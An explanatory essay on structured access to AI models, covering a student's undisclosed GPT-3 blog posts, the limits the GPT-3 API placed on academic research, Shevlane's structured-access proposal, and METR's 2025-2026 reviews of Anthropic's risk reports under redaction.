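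OpenAI did less well with Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate who used GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 to write self-help blog posts and passed them off as human work. Porr had no access of his own, so he asked a doctoral student to run his requests. He supplied a title, a summary and the first few sentences, then chose from five to ten continuations. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr published about one post a day for two weeks and then stopped of his own accord. OpenAI could not have detected the deception from the text alone, because it depended on where Porr posted the text and what he left out. The stunt was harmless, but it was a small case of what OpenAI had feared from GPT-2, and neither the vetting of users nor the monitoring caught it.

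The API does not fully resolve the Collingridge dilemma, even when monitoring works. OpenAI could see the text customers generated but not how it affected readers, and wider changes to society might take years to appear. The lab also had a financial reason not to ban a use that paying customers had come to depend on.

### What academics could not do

The API gave far more researchers access than the GPT-2 partnerships had. About four months after its launch, more than 15 universities were using it through a free academic programme. Outsiders measured GPT-3's mathematical ability, its truthfulness and its bias against Muslims. Users also got it to write computer code much better than OpenAI's staff had managed. Shevlane concludes that a model can become an object of shared research without anyone sharing its weights, but he lists five ways in which the API was worse than having them:

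- **Quotas.** Researchers had to ration their experiments. One group with free access became OpenAI's third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks, and the lab had to raise the cost with them.
- **The model's insides.** Nobody outside could inspect the weights or the activations, which show how strongly each unit in the network responds to a given input. Connor Leahy, who was by then studying such models full-time, had found in openly available ones that the second-to-last layer held the most information about meaning. He could not have done this work through the API.
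- **Alterations.** From December 2021 users could train GPT-3 further on their own data. They could not change particular weights to test what those weights did.
- **Training data.** JAN, a language researcher, pointed out that without the data nobody could be sure whether GPT-3 had worked out an answer or copied it from the internet.
- **Earlier versions.** OpenAI offered only finished models, so outsiders could not study how abilities had emerged during training.

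ROBIN thought the restrictions mattered less in practice than in theory, because researchers still had so much to learn about how smaller, downloadable models work inside. That is a fair point about basic questions, but smaller models don't help anyone studying an ability that only the largest models have. OpenAI could have closed some of the gaps more easily than others, by letting researchers search the training data without downloading it, as Shevlane suggests, or by offering versions of the model from different points in training. He also thinks OpenAI missed a chance to publish figures on what customers were using GPT-3 for, which would have helped social scientists decide where to look for its effects.

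### Structured access as a general method

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) turned the lessons of GPT-3 into a general proposal. Structured access means letting people use a model on its owner's computers, under rules, without giving them the weights. It requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, either through the model's design or through procedures such as vetting. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. A lab can try to build both into software that runs on a customer's own machine, for instance by encrypting the weights, but Shevlane considers this difficult.

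He also proposes ways for outsiders to examine a model's insides. A researcher could send the lab a program that analyses the model, and the lab could run it and return the results. Or the lab could give trusted researchers deeper access if they agreed not to reveal anything that would help others rebuild the model. It is an open question how much they could see without learning too much. Since many university labs could not afford to run such a service, Shevlane suggests a central organisation that would host many developers' models and decide who could do what with them.

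One objection to structured access is that it gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that open release does not share out that power either. Drawing on Hohfeld's terms, he says it gives each user a freedom to use the model but no say over how anyone else uses it. Freely available technology also does not always benefit the weak. For example, an employee cannot use an AI surveillance system to monitor the boss. These are good reasons not to equate openness with democracy, but they do not make a company's control democratic. For that, Shevlane relies on governments or independent bodies to set the rules and possibly require a minimum level of access for outside researchers.

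### Outside access in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has since given METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, access to internal evidence, which the GPT-3 API never offered. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, only some of which Anthropic had shared with METR.

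METR had much greater access later that year, when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent just over eleven weeks inside the company, until 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

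Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

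Even so, the public learned something from this access that Anthropic had not disclosed. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

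METR is in a similar position to Shevlane's trusted researchers, who see more than the public in return for keeping some of it secret. Academics with access to GPT-3 could check one another's work by repeating the experiments, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis without the data the company withheld.
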